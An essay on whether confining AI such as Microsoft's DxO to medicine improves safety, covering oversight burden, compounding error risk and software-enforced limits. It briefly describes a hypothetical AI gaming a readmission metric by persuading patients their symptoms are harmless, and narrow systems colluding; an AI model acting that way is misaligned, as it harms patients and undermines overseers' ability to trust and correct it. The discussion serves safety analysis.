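People can also misuse a system that works as its developers intended. Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, showed in an experiment done entirely on a computer that a model for designing medicines could propose highly toxic molecules instead. The model was narrow in competence and had almost no freedom or reach, because people supplied the harmful goal and would have had to carry out any later steps themselves.

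Confining an AI to medicine protects mainly against losing control of it, and much less against misuse. The risk of misuse depends on the branch of medicine. A system that diagnoses patients gives a malicious user little that a textbook doesn't, but one that designs drugs or studies viruses could help them a great deal. "Medical superintelligence" could eventually include both kinds of system, which would need very different rules about access.

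### What one company's restraint can achieve

Even if Microsoft builds only confined systems, other companies can build general agents. Suleyman acknowledges this collective action problem, in which less safe systems may develop faster and operate more freely. He thinks solving it will require companies and governments to coordinate. Semafor's Reed Albergotti reported in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (2025) that Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, a choice that a less careful competitor could exploit.

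DxO also depends on the general models that the narrow approach is supposed to make unnecessary. It achieved its headline results in both studies using general models from OpenAI, so a hospital that pays for DxO would indirectly pay for general models too. A medical model that didn't depend on another company's general model would avoid this, but the evidence so far suggests it might be less capable.

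Microsoft also plans AI that would work across many fields. The first application in Suleyman's essay is an AI companion for everyone, which would help people learn, act and be productive. He describes such companions as controllable and supportive, but the argument that a system is safer because it deals with one field can't apply to companions with such a broad purpose.

One reasonable argument for confining superintelligence to medicine is that successful medical systems could weaken the case for general agents. Better health care is one of the benefits people most often expect from superintelligence, so if confined systems can provide it, governments would give up less by restricting general agents. Drexler makes a similar argument about AI services in general, though he also warns that these services could make dangerous agents easier to build.

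Systems that are each confined to one field could also be combined into one with broad competence. In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI*, Belova, Kansal and colleagues (2026) propose "societies" of small specialist models, with an orchestrator that splits up each question and sends the parts to the right specialists. They want to save energy and improve reasoning, and they expect such a society to approach the breadth of a general AI.

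A system made of several parts might be easier to control than a single large model, because people can inspect the messages between the parts. Bengio and colleagues worry that narrow systems could collude. Drexler thinks developers can prevent this by giving the systems different training and roles, and having some check the others' work. DxO gets little of this protection, since the same model plays both Dr. Hypothesis and Dr. Challenger.

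### From answering questions to managing care

The safety argument is strongest for DxO as an adviser, and it gets weaker as DxO takes over more of a doctor's work.

| What DxO does | What the doctor still decides | Additional way to cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| Answers a doctor's question | Everything that happens to the patient | The doctor believes a wrong diagnosis |
| Proposes tests for approval | Whether to carry out each test | The doctor approves orders out of habit |
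| Orders tests itself | Treatment | The patient has a risky procedure before anyone notices a mistake |
| Manages care for months | Unusual cases | Small mistakes accumulate, or DxO pursues a target at the patient's expense |

Some invented numbers show how quickly the risk can grow. Suppose that a share *e* of DxO's decisions would harm the patient if nobody intervened. The doctor reviews a share *r* of all decisions and catches a share *c* of the harmful ones among them. If mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one harmful decision gets through in *n* decisions is

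1 − (1 − *e*(1 − *rc*))ⁿ.

With *e* at 1% and *c* at 90%, this gives:

| Use | Decisions per patient | Share reviewed | Chance that harm gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, with a doctor approving each order | 10 | All | 1% |
| Diagnosis, with DxO ordering tests itself | 10 | None | 10% |
| A year of care, with full review | 200 | All | 18% |
| A year of care, with spot checks | 200 | One in ten | 84% |

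The table shows that an error rate low enough for an adviser can be far too high for a system that runs a patient's care. Full review would be hardest to keep up in the third row, where each patient needs 200 approvals a year. Doctors make mistakes too, so the table doesn't show that patients would be worse off with DxO. Many of the mistakes in the table would also be minor or easy to reverse.

Managing care also makes a different kind of mistake possible. A diagnosis is right or wrong, but a system that manages care needs a measure of success to aim for, and most measures leave something out. Suppose a hospital trains DxO to reduce the number of patients who return within 30 days. DxO could do this by treating people better, or by persuading them that their new symptoms are harmless. Bengio and colleagues call this goal misspecification, and it can happen in a system with no knowledge or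 goals outside medicine.

Drexler suggests reducing this risk by training a system to predict what would follow from each option a doctor might choose, rather than rewarding it for whatever happens after the doctor chooses. Training on predictions doesn't reward the system for steering the doctor, as training on results might. This works as long as a person makes the choice, so it suits an adviser much better than a system that manages care by itself.

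Microsoft's definition of medical superintelligence blurs the distinction between medical systems and general agents, because it requires outperforming health systems at every stage of care, including coordination. A system that did this by itself would have to remember patients for months, deal with staff, insurers and pharmacies, and respond when plans went wrong. It would need broad competence, considerable autonomy and extensive access within the hospital, which would make it close to a general agent even if it worked only in medicine.

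### When the narrow goal is safer

A confined medical system is clearly safer than a general agent built on the same model if software outside the model enforces the limits. For example, a hospital could give DxO an account that can propose orders but not sign them, with no connection to the internet or to other hospital systems. These limits would hold even if the model behaved badly, whereas a model may not follow an instruction to stick to medicine.

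The limits also have to hold after DxO has proved useful. If it gives good advice for a year, managers will reasonably ask why a doctor still has to approve every blood test, and sometimes the doctor won't need to. But a record of good advice doesn't show that DxO can safely act alone, so each extension of its freedom or reach should need its own trial. Changing the underlying model should require at least repeating the safety tests, including those on non-medical questions.

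Whoever reviews DxO's advice must also have the skill and time to check it. A specialist who sees five suggestions a day is a real safeguard, but a nurse who approves 300 a day in a clinic without a doctor probably isn't. Patients there might still be better off with DxO. The case for using it would then rest on better care, and Microsoft couldn't also count the nurse's approval as a strong protection.

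Whether confining superintelligence to medicine makes the world safer depends mostly on whether confined systems replace general agents. If governments restricted general agents and relied on confined systems for medicine, they could avoid much of the danger that worries Suleyman and keep many of the benefits. If companies build both, patients may well gain from DxO, but the risk from general agents will be about the same as without it.
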